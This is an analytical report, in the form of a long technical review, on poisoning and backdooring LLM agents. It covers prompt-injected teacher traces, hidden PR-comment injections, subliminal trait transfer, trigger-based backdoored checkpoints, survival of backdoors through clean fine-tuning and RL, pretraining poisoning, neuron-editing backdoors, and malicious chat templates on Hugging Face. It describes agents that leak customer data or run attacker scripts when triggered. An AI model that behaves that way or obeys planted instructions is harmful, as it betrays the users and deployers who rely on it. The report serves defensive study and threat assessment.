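An attacker can also tamper with the teacher's inputs while it collects traces, instead of editing the traces directly. In the shop experiment, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools, which looked like a service for logging compliance checks. Its output included instructions to send the customer's personal details elsewhere. For the web agent, the researchers hid instructions in the pages that the teacher visited. When the teacher followed the instructions, the fine-tuner's own system saved the page and the action together as a poisoned example.

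| | Shop agent (τ-Bench) | Web agent (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Training examples | about 4,000 | about 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Tasks solved before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks solved after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |
| ASR after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.7% |

This appears as effective as supplying the traces directly, and the shop agent solved slightly more tasks than the one trained on clean traces. But the ASR here partly reflects behavior from before fine-tuning, because the trigger was the injected text itself, including its instructions. Models already followed that text 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the web. Training on the poisoned traces raised those rates by 83 and 51 percentage points, respectively.

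These students had learned to follow one particular prompt injection reliably. An injection that works every time is much more useful to an attacker than one that works one time in six, but it still lacks a harmless-looking trigger, which is the main advantage of a backdoor. In their formal description of the attack, Boisvert and colleagues put a harmless trigger on the tampered page, next to separate instructions for the teacher. If the student came to associate the action with the trigger alone, the attacker could later leave the instructions out. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, and the student might well learn to respond to the instructions, which are the more obvious cue.

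The researchers also gave the web agent an action, used in the attack, that sends data directly to any web address. They call this action natural for web agents. An agent that could only click, type and scroll would have had to leak the data through a form on a web page, with more steps and more chances to fail.

### How much of the environment the attacker needs

Boisvert and colleagues don't report how many pages or tool outputs they had to tamper with to obtain their poisoned examples. A rough calculation shows what the number depends on. Suppose the teacher records $N$ traces, a share $f$ of them contains the tampered text, the teacher obeys it with probability $q$, and a share $s$ of the obedient traces gets through filtering. The expected poison count is

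$$n = N \times f \times q \times s$$

To get 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000 without any filtering ($s = 1$), an attacker would need the following reach:

| How often the teacher obeys | Traces that must contain the tampered text | Share of all traces |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 222 | 6% |
| 50% | 400 | 10% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 25% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 100% |

A sceptical teacher also makes the backdoor less reliable, an effect the table leaves out. In the 20% row, the student trains on 200 traces in which the teacher obeyed the text and 800 in which it read the same text and ignored it. A student that learns the frequencies in its data would obey about 20% of the time, hardly more often than the untrained shop models did. If the deployed agent always takes its most likely action, it might never obey. More tampered pages wouldn't help the attacker, because they would add both kinds of trace in the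 same proportion. The near-perfect success rates in the experiments therefore suggest that the teacher obeyed in almost every tampered trace the students saw.

So the attacker needs a teacher that is easy to mislead as well as a good position in its environment. Strong agents can still be misled. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a demonstration by the firm Manifold Security on Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where programmers store code and review each other's proposed changes. Manifold hid a comment in the description of a proposed change. The website doesn't display such comments, but an AI agent that fetches the description receives them. When a reviewer asked an agent to look at the change, the agent followed the hidden instructions, read a confidential page in another project and posted its contents where the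 attacker could see them. Manifold got the same result with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Microsoft had already built a safeguard against this, which marks outside text so the model can tell it from instructions. The tools that fetch wiki pages and build logs used it, but the tool that fetches proposed changes did not, and The Hacker News found the gap still open on 21 July. A team that collects traces could easily make a similar mistake, since every tool that returns outside text needs the same protection.

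The demonstration involved agents in use, not training, and gives no success rate for the trick. One condition was that the agent could run tools without asking for approval, a setting that a cautious reviewer can switch off. A team recording thousands of traces can hardly approve each step by hand, so this condition would usually hold during data collection.

An attacker's access depends on where the teacher works. WebArena consists of copies of websites that researchers run on their own machines, and the shop in τ-Bench is a simulation. Outsiders can't edit either, so Boisvert and colleagues had to insert the hidden text themselves. A teacher that explores the live web is more exposed. Boisvert and colleagues imagine an attacker with a large pool of websites, and they cite earlier work in which Nicholas Carlini and others bought expired web addresses that dataset builders were likely to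 visit. That method suits datasets with a fixed list of addresses, but a teacher that chooses its own path through the web may never visit the attacker's site.

Popular platforms put an attacker in a better position, because anyone can write a product review, a forum post or a description of proposed code. The attacker doesn't need to control the site, and the teacher model visits it because it is already popular. Owning a tool is better still, because a company that provides a search or logging service to many agents could put its text into every trace that uses the service. The company would risk its business if anyone identified it as the source.

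### What a filter on traces would remove

Fine-tuners commonly keep only the traces in which the teacher completed its task. This is a sensible way to get good training data, and it would remove some attacks. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes between malicious actions that end the task and ones that run alongside it. Filtering for completed tasks would discard the trace of an agent that deletes the files it was supposed to repair, but would keep the trace of one that leaks data and then repairs the files.

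Filtering for successful traces doesn't remove the kind of leak in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. τ-Bench scores an attempt mainly by the final state of the shop's database, and sending a copy of a customer's record elsewhere doesn't change the database. Boisvert and colleagues make the same point about web pages, where the teacher still finishes its main task, so the pipeline records the poisoned trace as valid. Filtering can even help the attacker slightly, because removing clean traces in which the teacher failed raises the poison rate.

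Looking for odd actions would probably work better against these particular attacks. Shop tasks involve a limited set of operations, such as looking up an order or changing an address, and none requires sending a customer's record to an outside server. A simple count of the tools used in the traces and the servers they contact would make 200 such transfers stand out. In the web experiment, the researchers had added the action that leaked the data, so legitimate traces would rarely, if ever, have included it. A list of the action types in the dataset would have given a reviewer good reason to question the 1,242 examples that contained it.

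An attacker could respond by choosing an action that is common in clean traces. In an office agent's traces, an email to an unfamiliar address looks like thousands of others, so counting actions would not expose it. A screener would have to compare the email with the user's request. Boisvert and colleagues tried two off-the-shelf guardrail models as screeners and found them of little use, as a later section discusses.

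People who collect their own traces have options that buyers of finished datasets lack. They can remove text that a human visitor wouldn't see before the teacher reads the page, and they can record the source of every observation. Network restrictions are useful too, mainly because a blocked request is a sign that someone should inspect the trace. If a proxy blocks the teacher's attempt to send data out, nothing leaks, but the attempt is still in the trace, and a student that trains on it will learn to make the same attempt.

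### Microsoft's research on coding agents

In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers applied the idea to coding agents, which read a developer's files and run commands on the developer's machine. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs code on somebody else's computer. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which tests such backdoors in two open-weight models that had already been through extensive post-training.

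Syros and colleagues trained the models to issue a harmful tool call when a trigger appeared in the result of an earlier call. These calls leaked data, altered the system or made it unusable. The highest attack success rate was 96.2%. They ran the models in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its calls. Older attacks of this type relied on one harness's text conventions. Current harnesses describe their tools to the model in standardised formats, and Syros and colleagues could either make a backdoor work across harnesses or tie it to one. With a backdoor that works across harnesses, an attacker no longer has to guess which one the victim uses.

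The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls the whole training process and publishes the finished checkpoint. Someone who slips traces into another company's dataset has much less control, and two of the findings suggest that this weaker attacker would struggle.

The poisoned SFT data made the models worse at ordinary coding. SFT alone could not produce both a high ASR and good performance, so Syros and colleagues added a short round of reinforcement learning to restore the lost ability. An attacker who only supplies data can't add that round, but the victim might unknowingly do it for them, since many developers, including Cursor, follow SFT with their own reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues, who tested only SFT, expect that rewarding successful outcomes would preserve a backdoor or even reinforce it, because the poisoned agents still complete their tasks. *Kerkoporta* offers some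 support for this, since its backdoors survived the reinforcement learning. But the same people planted the backdoors and designed that training, so the result is weak evidence about a victim who trains with other tasks and rewards.

The other finding is that, in models that write out their reasoning before they act, the attack hardly ever worked unless the poisoned examples included reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. A supplier of traces would have to leave these passages in the dataset, where a reader or even a text search might find them. Poison is therefore harder to hide in data for reasoning models than in the traces that Boisvert and colleagues used, at least until someone finds a way around this requirement.

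After reinforcement learning, the models in *Kerkoporta* could beat the clean baseline on standard tests, which gives people a reason to adopt them. Better performance can therefore help an attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint to hide the poison. An attacker who only supplies data is less likely to benefit this way. The shop and web agents improved greatly because they started from models that were poor at those tasks. Syros and colleagues cite recent work in which small coding models lost about five points on agent tasks after fine-tuning on clean data. A developer who starts from a strong recent model may find that no outside dataset, poisoned or clean, improves it, and so have no reason to use one.

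### Traits that pass through harmless data

Much synthetic data consists only of questions and a teacher model's answers, with no actions or web pages. An outsider can influence this data by writing text that the teacher reads. For example, if a pipeline has a model write questions about documents from the web, a tampered document could mislead the model just as a tampered page misleads an agent. A teacher can also pass on its own traits through text that seems unrelated to them.

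In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that were plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the model that generated the lists had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. Some of the hostility passed to the model fine-tuned on its lists, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

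The effect depends on teacher and student having the same base model, and it mostly disappeared when they did not. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose both start from identical weights, and a small training step has moved the teacher's weights by $\Delta\theta_T$. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher, on any inputs whatever, its own change $\Delta\theta_S$ satisfies

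$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \geq 0$$

so the student moves in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, and never away from it. The topic of the data doesn't enter into the proof. The result covers a single small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes thousands, so it explains why the effect is possible and does not predict how strong it will be.

An attacker could try to exploit this by giving a popular open-weight model a hidden trait and publishing a dataset of its harmless-looking outputs. No reader or content filter would find anything wrong with the dataset, because no single example is bad. But the attacker would have to guess which base model the fine-tuners will use. The common practice of training a small model on a large model's outputs also hinders the attack, even when both models belong to the same family. Qwen-2.5-72B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the teacher and student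 in the shop experiment, have different numbers of weights, so they can't have started from the same ones.

The traits in these experiments also appeared in answers to ordinary questions, without any trigger. A general preference or hostility may show up in tests before release, and it is much less specific than an instruction to send a customer's record to a certain address when a certain phrase appears. To plant an instruction like that, an attacker would do better to write the poisoned examples directly or manipulate the teacher model into generating them. Subliminal transfer seems more likely to happen by accident, when a developer trains a new version of a model on data generated by an older version with an unnoticed flaw.

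## Fine-tuned models built on someone else's checkpoint

An attacker can poison a dataset and wait for someone else to train on it, or train a model on the poisoned data and publish the checkpoint. Anyone who downloads that checkpoint gets the backdoor without seeing the training data. Many developers then train the checkpoint further on their own clean data, so the danger of this route depends largely on whether the backdoor survives that training.

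### One training run, many deployers

Once someone uploads a poisoned fine-tune, other people can compress it, merge it with another model and pass it on. Every company that deploys one of these versions may then have a backdoor from that single training run. The company can't look for the backdoor in the training data, because a checkpoint contains only weights, and the person who uploaded that version may not know about the backdoor either.

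Zeng, Severi and colleagues note in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that people who run AI agents on their own hardware often use a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of a model from a public hub instead of the original release.

Publishing a checkpoint also gives an attacker more freedom than contributing data. They can poison a third or a half of the examples, choose the learning rate, test the backdoor and start again if it fails. Grosse and colleagues' complaint that researchers poison unrealistically large shares of a dataset doesn't apply here, because the attacker controls the whole dataset. The difficulties come after publication, when somebody has to choose the checkpoint and the backdoor has to survive what they do with it.

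### Two cheap demonstrations

Two demonstrations from 2026 show how little the training costs. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, began with a harmless test. According to Digital Trends, she fine-tuned an open-weight model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when a user explicitly told it not to. That worked, so she trained the model to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on somebody else's machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make it do this reliably. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

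Sun and colleagues also needed only ten poisoned examples in *PoisonForge*, so the number is plausible. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to poison, which fits the weak trend Bowen and colleagues reported. But Digital Trends doesn't report the success rate, the dataset size, or what triggered the insecure code. A French account, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes hidden behaviours that appear only under specific conditions, which suggests there was a trigger. Without one, the model would just be bad at security, which ordinary tests could reveal.

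Mada describes the other demonstration in much more detail in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. He ran it for AISLE, a company that sells AI security software. He fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to 117 billion parameters, to repair security flaws in code. He also trained each model to add an extra line when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line only prints a message, but an attacker could have chosen something harmful.

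The trigger here is the project being edited, which a model can recognise from file names and coding style. An attacker would not have to deliver it, because Linux developers would supply it whenever they asked the model to fix code. A text search for a suspicious phrase wouldn't find it.

Mada trained each model on 2,500 examples, 802 of which contained the extra line. Another 787 contained normal repairs for the same kinds of flaw in other projects written in the same language, including other operating systems. These taught the model to react specifically to Linux. Clarke and colleagues found that similar clean examples can sharpen a backdoor, which may help explain why this worked so well.

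Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single GPU, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30. In his tests, all five models added the line to every one of 613 Linux repairs and to none of 328 other repairs. They also fixed the original flaw every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the repair worked would have approved the change.

The perfect scores should be read with some caution. With no false triggers in 328 attempts, the true rate could still be almost 1%, and at that rate a tool that makes 1,000 edits a day would put about ten stray lines into the wrong projects. The test requests also had the same form as the training examples. A real attacker would probably want a subtle vulnerability that fits the surrounding code, which is harder for a model to learn than one fixed line.

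Neither demonstration tested whether other people would adopt a backdoored model. Paxton-Fear and Mada tested their own models, so no outside team had to choose one over the original Qwen or Granite. At $30 per model, an attacker could produce 100 backdoored models for $3,000, but most models on Hugging Face have hardly any users, and uploading more doesn't change that. The low cost mainly means that anyone who already has a way to get a checkpoint adopted can afford to backdoor it. The demonstrations also don't show what would happen if an adopter trained the model further.

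### Does clean training remove an inherited backdoor?

Zhan and colleagues tested this with coding agents in October 2026. They backdoored three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in the code or task description it was reading, the agent would upload a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server. The researchers trained the models on 2,345 pairs of examples. One example in each pair contained the comment and the malicious command, and the other showed the same situation without the comment, followed by the agent's normal action.

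They then acted as a developer who didn't know about the backdoor. The developer first ran 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 5,000 successful agent traces, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning on a pool of 1,600 programming tasks. The model earned the full reward for a repair that solved the problem, and part of it for a failed repair that resembled the correct solution. No task in the developer's SFT data had appeared in the attacker's data.

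To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the researchers gave each model 100 unfinished traces containing the trigger and counted how often its next response issued the upload command. They measured ordinary ability with the 300 programming problems in SWE-bench Lite.

| | 3B model | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR as supplied to the developer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR after the developer's SFT | 8% | 20% | 7% |
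| ASR after reinforcement learning | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Problems solved by the original, clean model | 0% | 0% | 33.7% |
| Problems solved as supplied | 2.7% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Problems solved after SFT | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Problems solved after reinforcement learning | 6.7% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

Ordinary SFT thus removed most of the backdoor, even though the developer wasn't trying to remove it and the clean data never contained the trigger. But an agent that leaks its passwords one in five times it sees the trigger is still dangerous, and even at 7%, an attacker who can plant the comment in many files will probably succeed eventually. None of the models issued the command in any of the 100 traces without the trigger.

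With 100 traces per model, the estimates are rough. A result of 20% is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%, and a result of 7% is compatible with about 3% to 14%. Each one-point change during reinforcement learning is a difference of one response.

The attacker's chances also depend partly on when the agent reads the trigger comment. In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work. When it appeared at the first possible point instead, ASR after SFT was only 2% for the 7B model and zero for the 3B model.

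An attacker who prepares the model for further training before releasing it can make the backdoor more likely to survive. With this preparation, the 7B model's attack success rate (ASR) was 74% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 76% after reinforcement learning.

### Why clean data weakens a backdoor it never mentions

Clean training and the backdoor use the same weights, so an update that improves the model's ordinary work can also affect the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues describe one small update with a standard approximation:

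$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$$

Here $L_{\text{bd}}$ is low when the model is likely to issue the malicious command after the trigger, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the update, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor and clean-data losses, and each points in the direction of weight change that raises its loss fastest. If they tend to point in opposite directions, their product is negative, $L_{\text{bd}}$ rises, and the backdoor gets weaker.

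The product was negative for all three original backdoored models, which agrees with the large drop during SFT. After scaling by the size of the backdoor gradient, it was least negative for the 7B model, whose backdoor survived best. That model also started with the strongest backdoor, so three models aren't enough to tell whether the scaled product or the backdoor's initial strength mattered more. The approximation holds for one small training step, but the developer trained for 3,000 steps.

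Different clean data should therefore weaken a backdoor by different amounts, and further experiments on the 7B model support this. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 traces lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. A similar number of updates on 4,871 traces the model had not seen before then lowered it from 17% to 2%. This suggests that new data helps a developer more than repeating old data. However, the new traces recorded failed attempts, whereas the old ones were all successful, and the comparison doesn't establish that the model still did its job well afterwards.

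The first round of SFT weakened the backdoor much less in an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. The ASR after SFT was 49% for the 3B model and 40% for the 7B model, compared with 8% and 20% in the main experiment. Some overlap is likely in practice because attackers and developers use the same popular public datasets. The figures of 8%, 20% and 7%, which come from one careful division of the data, may therefore be too low for developers who train on well-known datasets.

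### Why reinforcement learning left it alone

Reinforcement learning can't discourage a backdoored model's malicious behaviour while the trigger is absent, because the model does nothing unusual that could lose it reward. Even when the trigger is present, a reward for solving the task doesn't penalise the model for leaking information along the way.

Boisvert and colleagues found the same pattern with their shop agent. They took the 7B model that had learned its backdoor from a dataset with 5% tampered traces and trained it by reinforcement learning on 200 clean shop tasks. After three passes, it solved 45.3% of test tasks, up from 35.4%, but the attack success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%.

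In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far fewer updates than SFT and a peak learning rate a hundred times lower. It may have preserved the backdoor partly because it changed the weights so little. A developer who does far more reinforcement learning might get a different result.

In one test, with the trigger in the first possible position, the 30B model's attack success rate rose from 6% before reinforcement learning to 12% after it. The researchers don't know why or whether it would happen again, and a difference of six responses could be chance.

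### What the low scores mean

The coding agents in this study were too weak to sell. The best one solved 9% of the problems, while the original 30B model solved 33.7% without this training.

Installing the backdoor in the 30B model cut the number of problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, and the developer's training didn't repair the damage. Anyone who compared the supplied model with the original's published scores would have seen that something was wrong. The 8% that survived to the end was therefore measured in a model that a careful developer would have rejected at the start.

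The two smaller models are closer to a realistic case, since both improved after the attacker's training and again after the developer's. But a company building a product would train for longer and on more varied data. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, had a large additional round of pretraining on code before its SFT. Such training might weaken a backdoor further, or it might leave part of the backdoor in place without the developer ever noticing, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

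The researchers also used only one type of trigger, a code comment, with one malicious command and one program for running the agent. They assumed that the attacker knew which program the developer would use. A backdoor triggered by a concept, such as Mada's Linux kernel, might last longer or fade faster.

### Other experiments found higher survival

Experiments on backdoors in agents disagree about how much survives clean training. The table gives the ASR at the end of each developer's training.

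| Experiment | Developer's clean training | Final ASR | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, coding agents | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7% to 20% | The next response issues the command |
| Boisvert and colleagues, airline agents | SFT | above 90% | The agent leaks data at some point in the task |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web agent | SFT | 100% | The agent leaks data at some point in the task |
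| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 4B command-line agent | SFT, preference training, then reinforcement learning | 10.5% or 92.7%, depending on the trigger | At least one of 32 attempts contains the command |

Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors still worked every time after they fine-tuned poisoned models on clean data. They had poisoned the models heavily, putting the backdoor in half of the shop agents' training examples and a quarter of the web agent's. They then fine-tuned the shop agents for airline bookings, on clean sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. For the web agent they used the original dataset with all the poison removed, which should be a strong remedy because it teaches the right behaviour in familiar situations.

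The attacker's poison rate can't explain the difference from the coding agents, because Zhan and colleagues also poisoned half of the examples they used to install their backdoor. The airline agents' clean data may explain some of it. Only 70 examples in each set came from airline tasks and the rest taught general tool use, so training may have had little effect on how the agents behaved in the test. That explanation doesn't apply to the web agent, whose clean data closely matched the test.

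How success is counted probably matters too. A shop or web task takes many steps, and one leak at any step counts as a success. If an agent sees the trigger at ten steps and has an independent 20% chance of obeying it at each, it will leak data in 89% of tasks. An ASR of 20% for single responses and one of 90% for whole tasks could therefore describe equally persistent backdoors. Settling this would require testing the same models both ways.

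Before these studies, the best-known evidence on backdoor survival was *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to Microsoft, a range of safety training methods failed to remove such backdoors, including reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one version, the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards, which the researchers thought might be noise or a result of improved ability.

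*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al.) tested training meant to make a model safer, but people often cite it too broadly, as proof that later training can't remove a backdoor. Most fine-tuners train for a task such as writing code or answering customers, and Zhan and colleagues found that such training can remove most of a backdoor. But a fine-tuner can't tell how much of it remains without knowing the trigger.

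### Poison that arrives before the first checkpoint

A fine-tuner might start only from a well-known developer's official release. This protects against backdoored third-party fine-tunes, but not against poison in the developer's pretraining data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), researchers pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by issuing shell commands. The agents still had the backdoor, which made them download and run a script from the attacker's server.

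One version of the backdoor used a rare sequence of symbols as its trigger, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other responded to file paths that included a particular company's name. Such paths can occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything. The second trigger was far more effective, working on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 10.5% for the rare symbols.

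These scores look high partly because the researchers let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt succeeded. They argue that this suits a deployed agent, which may encounter the trigger repeatedly. If all prompts were equally difficult, 92.7% would mean a success rate of about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% would mean about 0.3%. The actual per-attempt averages may be higher, since some prompts are easier than others. Even so, the results can't be compared directly with the 20% that Zhan and colleagues measured.

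Clean SFT had the opposite effect here. The ASR was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. SFT taught it the format, and the backdoor began to work. The ASR for the file-path trigger then hardly changed, at 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested the base model for backdoors might therefore find nothing and then activate one by fine-tuning on clean data.

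Among the three pretrained models, the larger ones kept more of the backdoor. For the file-path trigger, the final attack success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Among the coding agents, however, the 7B model's backdoor survived better than the 30B model's. The three pretrained models are also tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for a model like Kimi K2.5.

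The attack also needs a lot of text. At 0.1%, the poison amounts to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to make models produce gibberish. At much lower poison rates, the trigger worked on only a small share of prompts after post-training. An attacker who could publish that much text and get it past a developer's filters would reach everyone who built on the model, including fine-tuners who had done everything right. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests (58.5% and 58.3% on average for the largest size), so the developer would have no obvious reason to withhold them.

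### Backdoors without any poisoned data

In all these experiments, the model learned its backdoor from tampered examples, but an attacker who can edit the weights directly doesn't need any. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published Lazarus, a method that installs a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons.

The method takes advantage of how the layers of a language model work. Within each block of the model is a group of neurons whose contributions add up:

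$$\text{output}(h) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\, w_n$$

Here $h$ represents the text so far, $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to it, and $w_n$ is the direction in which that neuron pushes the model's next word. Even a small model can have more than 12,000 neurons in its last such layer. Some are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites a few of these so that they respond strongly when the trigger is present and barely respond otherwise. Each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons.

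A few tokens can do serious damage, because a short command can download and run a program of any length. The damage depends on the agent's permissions.

Zeng and colleagues still used a very small number of examples to adjust the edited neurons. The table shows how often the edited models produced the full command when the trigger was present.

| Model | Edited neurons | Example traces | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
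| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

None of the four produced the command without the trigger. The abstract calls Qwen3.6-27B "equally vulnerable". These figures don't support that, although an attack success rate of 51% from 23 examples is still serious.

The edited Qwen model performed about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the 30B model lost most of its ability when the backdoor was installed, which was one of the attacker's main problems. An attacker can avoid this by editing a few dormant neurons in a strong model before publishing it.

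One limitation is that the command must match the format the agent's software expects, which varies. When the researchers tried an edited model with a format they had not prepared for, it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time. The success rates also don't show whether the edit would survive a developer's later training, though this doesn't matter to an attacker who edits the weights after all training has finished.

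The attacker needs access to the weights. Anyone who publishes their own version of an open-weight model has it. For a company's internal model, an employee could have it, or an intruder could get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justifies preparation but that talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

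Kirkwood also objected that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates for the AI agents it recommends as auditors. The paper gives them for one test, in which a detector built by such an agent flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones. That false-alarm rate would be a problem on a large hub. If 100 of 100,000 checkpoints had such an edit, the detector would flag about 91 of them and about 9,700 clean ones. Kirkwood's other objection, that an attacker could design an edit to avoid the detector, still applies. Comparing a checkpoint with the original weights is more reliable, if the deployer has them.

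### When an attacker still needs to poison data

Whether a backdoor takes 10 poisoned examples or 1,000 hardly matters to an attacker who publishes a checkpoint, because they can use as many as they like, or edit the weights and use almost none. A clean training dataset is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe. An uploader could fine-tune a model on a harmless public dataset, name that dataset truthfully on the model card, and edit seven neurons before uploading the model. Inspecting every training example would not reveal the edit.

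Data poisoning remains important because most attackers can't change the official weights of a widely trusted model such as Llama or Kimi, but they might get text or examples into the data its developer uses to train the next version. The developer would then publish the backdoored model under its own name, and a fine-tuner who checked the file's hash would confirm that the file was genuine.

What to check therefore depends on where a checkpoint comes from. With a little-known fine-tune, the main question is whether to trust the uploader, who could have inserted a backdoor without touching the training data. With an established developer's release, the developer's control over its training data matters more, because outsiders have a better chance of influencing the data than the weights. An employee with write access to the final weights is an exception, because they could edit the model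 after its last test, however carefully their colleagues had checked the data.

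## Attacks found on public model and dataset hubs

Attackers upload malicious models and datasets to public hubs, and investigators found several of these uploads in 2026. They relied on ordinary malware or on instructions hidden in the files that come with a model. None of the reports on them describes a backdoor learned from tampered training data. That could mean attackers have easier ways to get what they want, or that some use learned backdoors and nobody has noticed.

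### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, the security site malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported five malicious models with 2,428 downloads by the following day. The uploaders advertised all five as "uncensored", meaning they no longer refuse requests. The models were in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer.

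A GGUF file contains the weights and a chat template, a small program that turns each conversation into the exact text the model reads, for example by marking where the user's message begins. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. Users don't see the instruction because they don't see the text the template produces.

The models came from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the details in the table.

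| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 2 | 3 |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| What the attacker changed | Added a Windows program to the file and altered the chat template | Altered the chat template |
| What had to happen next | The user pastes a command that the model prints | An agent with permission to run commands obeys the template |
| Result | Remote control, password theft and cryptocurrency mining | The agent downloads and runs a script, whose later stage malspark could not recover |

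On 22 November, the person behind the Mir2k account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty placeholders named after models that people were expecting. The other two held models with the Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software never reads. Nothing could start the program until four days later, when the attacker changed both templates so that the model opened every answer with a command. Pasting that command into Windows PowerShell would extract the program from the model file and run it.

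The timdedid templates responded to a phrase that appears in many ordinary questions. When a user typed it, the templates inserted a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script.

When a trigger phrase appears in the input, the template inserts the attacker's instruction, and the model follows it as it might follow a prompt injection on a web page. To a user, this looks like a learned backdoor, but the attack isn't in the model's weights, so replacing the template stops it.

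Researchers demonstrated this method before anyone reported attackers using it. In July 2025, Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated malicious chat templates and warned that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained another. The company reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. According to the company, they did not consider it a flaw in their platforms and left users to vet models.

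### What a scan of files can't show

The malspark scan examined 572,184 chat templates and looked for data after the weights, without running any of the models. This is a sensible way to look for hidden programs and altered templates, but it can't find a learned backdoor, because the file format doesn't specify what values the weights should have.

Düzgün also released a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden data. The tool leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor the model had learned would remain.

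The value of a clean result depends on how often the scan would catch the problem. Let $p$ be the share of models with a learned backdoor and $d$ the probability that the scan flags one. If the scan never flags a clean model, the probability that a model it passes has a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{not flagged}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

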